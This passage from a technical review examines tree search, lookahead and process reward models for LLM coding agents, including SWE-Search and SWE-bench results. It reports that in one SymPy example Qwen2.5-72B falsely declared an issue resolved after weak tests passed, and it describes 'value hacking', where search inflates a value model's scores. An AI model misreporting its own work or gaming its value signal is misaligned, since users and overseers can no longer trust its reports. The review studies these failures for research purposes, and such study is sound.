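The first two terms are the standard MCTS rule, with V as the value estimate. The last two are an early bonus and a late penalty that depend on the depth d. In an ordinary MCTS descent, the depth terms would cancel, because siblings have the same depth. But the paper's formula takes the maximum over all nodes and actions, and the default settings turn on a best-first strategy, so the search appears to compare nodes across the tree.

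Both depth terms favour shallow nodes, whereas the bonuses in LiteSearch and DeepSearch favoured deep ones. They are intended to encourage wide exploration at first and then discourage long detours. The published defaults include a bonus factor of 200 and a depth weight of 0.8. If these are α and γ, and β is also 0.8, the bonus is 200 at depth 1, 90 at depth 2 and 8 at depth 5. A node at depth 1 would then score higher than a node at depth 5 unless the shallower node's value was at least 193 points lower. A limit of three expansions per node keeps the search from staying near the root indefinitely.

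The exploration bonus is tiny by comparison. With the default C of 1.41, a step with one visit out of 100 gets a bonus of about 3 points on a 200-point scale. Unless the program rescales the values first, the bonus affects the choice only between nodes with nearly equal values.

The table shows the share of issues that each model resolved with and without search. The last two columns show how often each selection method picked a correct repair, counting only issues for which the search found at least one. One method takes the repair with the highest average value along its path, and the other has several copies of the language model debate up to five candidates.

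| Model | Without search | SWE-Search | Correct pick: average value | Correct pick: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 77% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 79% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 33% | 67% |

All five models improved, by about 5 percentage points on average. Another table in the paper gives Llama's result with search as 21.0%. Antoniades and colleagues report a mean relative improvement of 23%, but the percentages in their table are each gain divided by the score with search. Dividing by the score without search gives about 30%.

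These results compare the whole system with one run of the same agent, so they don't isolate the effect of the depth terms. They also don't show whether tree search works better than using the same computation for separate attempts.

Debate picked a correct repair 84% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the average value. Without Llama, the difference falls from 11 points to 6. The average value may do worse partly because it combines ratings from prompts that use different scales. A repair that began with several well-chosen searches can have a high average even if its final edit is wrong.

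In one of the paper's examples, from the mathematics library SymPy, weak tests misled the agent. Qwen2.5-72B edited the code and, when its tests passed, incorrectly reported that the issue was resolved. The rating prompt produced a low score and feedback that tests were missing. When the search returned to the parent node, the model used this feedback to write new tests, which failed, and then made further edits that resolved the issue.

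The same example also shows a problem with averaging. The low score reduced the average for that part of the tree, but the explanation that came with it made the next attempt more likely to succeed. An average of past results can't reflect that improvement until the search tries again.

### When the search cannot go back

SWE-Search saves every code change in git, a version-control system, so it can return to an earlier node by resetting the test environment and applying the saved changes. Restoring files isn't enough when an agent can run arbitrary commands. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) studies SWE-agent, which works inside a Docker container, an isolated environment for running software. Its commands may start background processes, which the available tools for saving a running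 container can't reliably restore.

The search could instead start a fresh container and repeat every action. But returning to a node then takes longer the deeper it is, especially if the actions include compiling code or running long test suites. The repeated actions may also lead to a different state, because their results can depend on the time, external systems or the order in which processes run. Best-first search and MCTS both need to return to earlier nodes, so they don't suit this setting.

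Zainullina and colleagues use two methods that only move forward. In *one-step lookahead*, the policy proposes several next actions, a value model scores them before any runs, and the agent carries out the best one, so the method compares only siblings. In *trajectory selection*, the agent makes several separate attempts from the start, and the value model picks one by scoring each attempt's last action. This compares attempts of different lengths, but only after they have finished.

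The main policy had 72 billion parameters and the value model had 70 billion. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, the agent resolved 22.8% without guidance, 32.4% with lookahead among four actions, 37.6% with selection among ten attempts, and 44.1% with both methods. On all of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the agent with eight candidate actions and 15 attempts resolved 40.8%.

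The value model also took the policy's name as input, so it could learn different success probabilities for different policies in the same state, unlike a PRM that sees only the problem and the steps. With GPT-4o, whose runs were not in the training data, lookahead still raised the success rate from 22.0% to 29.2%.

Another experiment used a training target that multiplied the final result by a discount factor γ for each remaining action. With γ = 0.95, an action that leads to certain success scores 1 if it is the last one, but 0.36 if 20 more must follow. Lookahead resolved more issues as γ approached 1. With stronger discounting, the agent finished sooner and tended to skip necessary work such as reproducing the issue or testing the repair. A target that favours nearly finished work can therefore reduce performance even when the search compares only siblings.

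These studies offer only indirect evidence about whether value estimates are calibrated at each depth. Zainullina and colleagues plot the value model's average score at each step, separately for successful and failed runs. The two averages move apart as the runs progress. Exact success probabilities would also move apart, so the separation is consistent with calibration but doesn't establish it. Antoniades and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V2.5 could serve as a "well-calibrated value function" because its average values picked correct repairs almost as often as debate did. This is evidence that the model ranks finished repairs well, but not that its values are calibrated.

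The plotted averages could be checked against the runs' outcomes. At any step, the average score over all runs still in progress should equal the share of those runs that eventually succeed. This wouldn't require returning to earlier states, because a run's final outcome can be compared with its score at every step. A mismatch at some step would show that the scores there are too high or too low on average, but a match wouldn't prove calibration, since errors at high and low scores could cancel.

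Lookahead also raised the average scores of failed runs, which Zainullina and colleagues call "value hacking". This is the same selection effect as in mathematics. They recommend repeatedly retraining the value model on runs from the guided search.

### Can a mathematics PRM judge code?

PRMs for mathematics have more published training data than PRMs for code, so it would be useful if they also worked on code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI-26), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code. They used each PRM to choose among complete solutions to programming problems, apparently eight per problem. The table gives average accuracy over four code benchmarks for three policies.

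| Policy | Single solution | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in two. Its largest advantage was on LiveCodeBench with the 7-billion-parameter policy, where it scored 22.6% compared with 18.7% for the code PRM. The code PRM's largest advantage was on MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems, where it scored 79.6% with QwQ compared with 76.2% for the mathematics PRM. With QwQ on BigCodeBench, a fourth set of programming problems, neither PRM improved on the score from generating a single solution.

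This is reasonable evidence that a mathematics PRM can help choose among finished programs. It doesn't show that mathematics is better training material for judging code, because the training labels also differed. The mathematics data came from two existing sets, filtered to keep only examples where several language models agreed on the location of the error. For the code data, language models wrote the solutions and labelled the steps.

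Part of what transfers may be a preference for a style of reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared the internal activity that solutions produce in a reference model. The mathematics and code solutions that the PRMs selected were more similar than unselected ones (30.95 versus 26.75). Solutions that reconsidered earlier steps also tended to score higher. Rewarding reconsideration could help in both subjects, but it could also favour a long solution that revisits its steps over an equally correct shorter one.

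Both PRMs were trained to predict whether each step is correct, not whether the policy will succeed from there. Chen and colleagues compared beam search and MCTS with best-of-N only on mathematics, so their code results don't show how well a mathematics PRM would rank an unfinished program against a nearly complete one.
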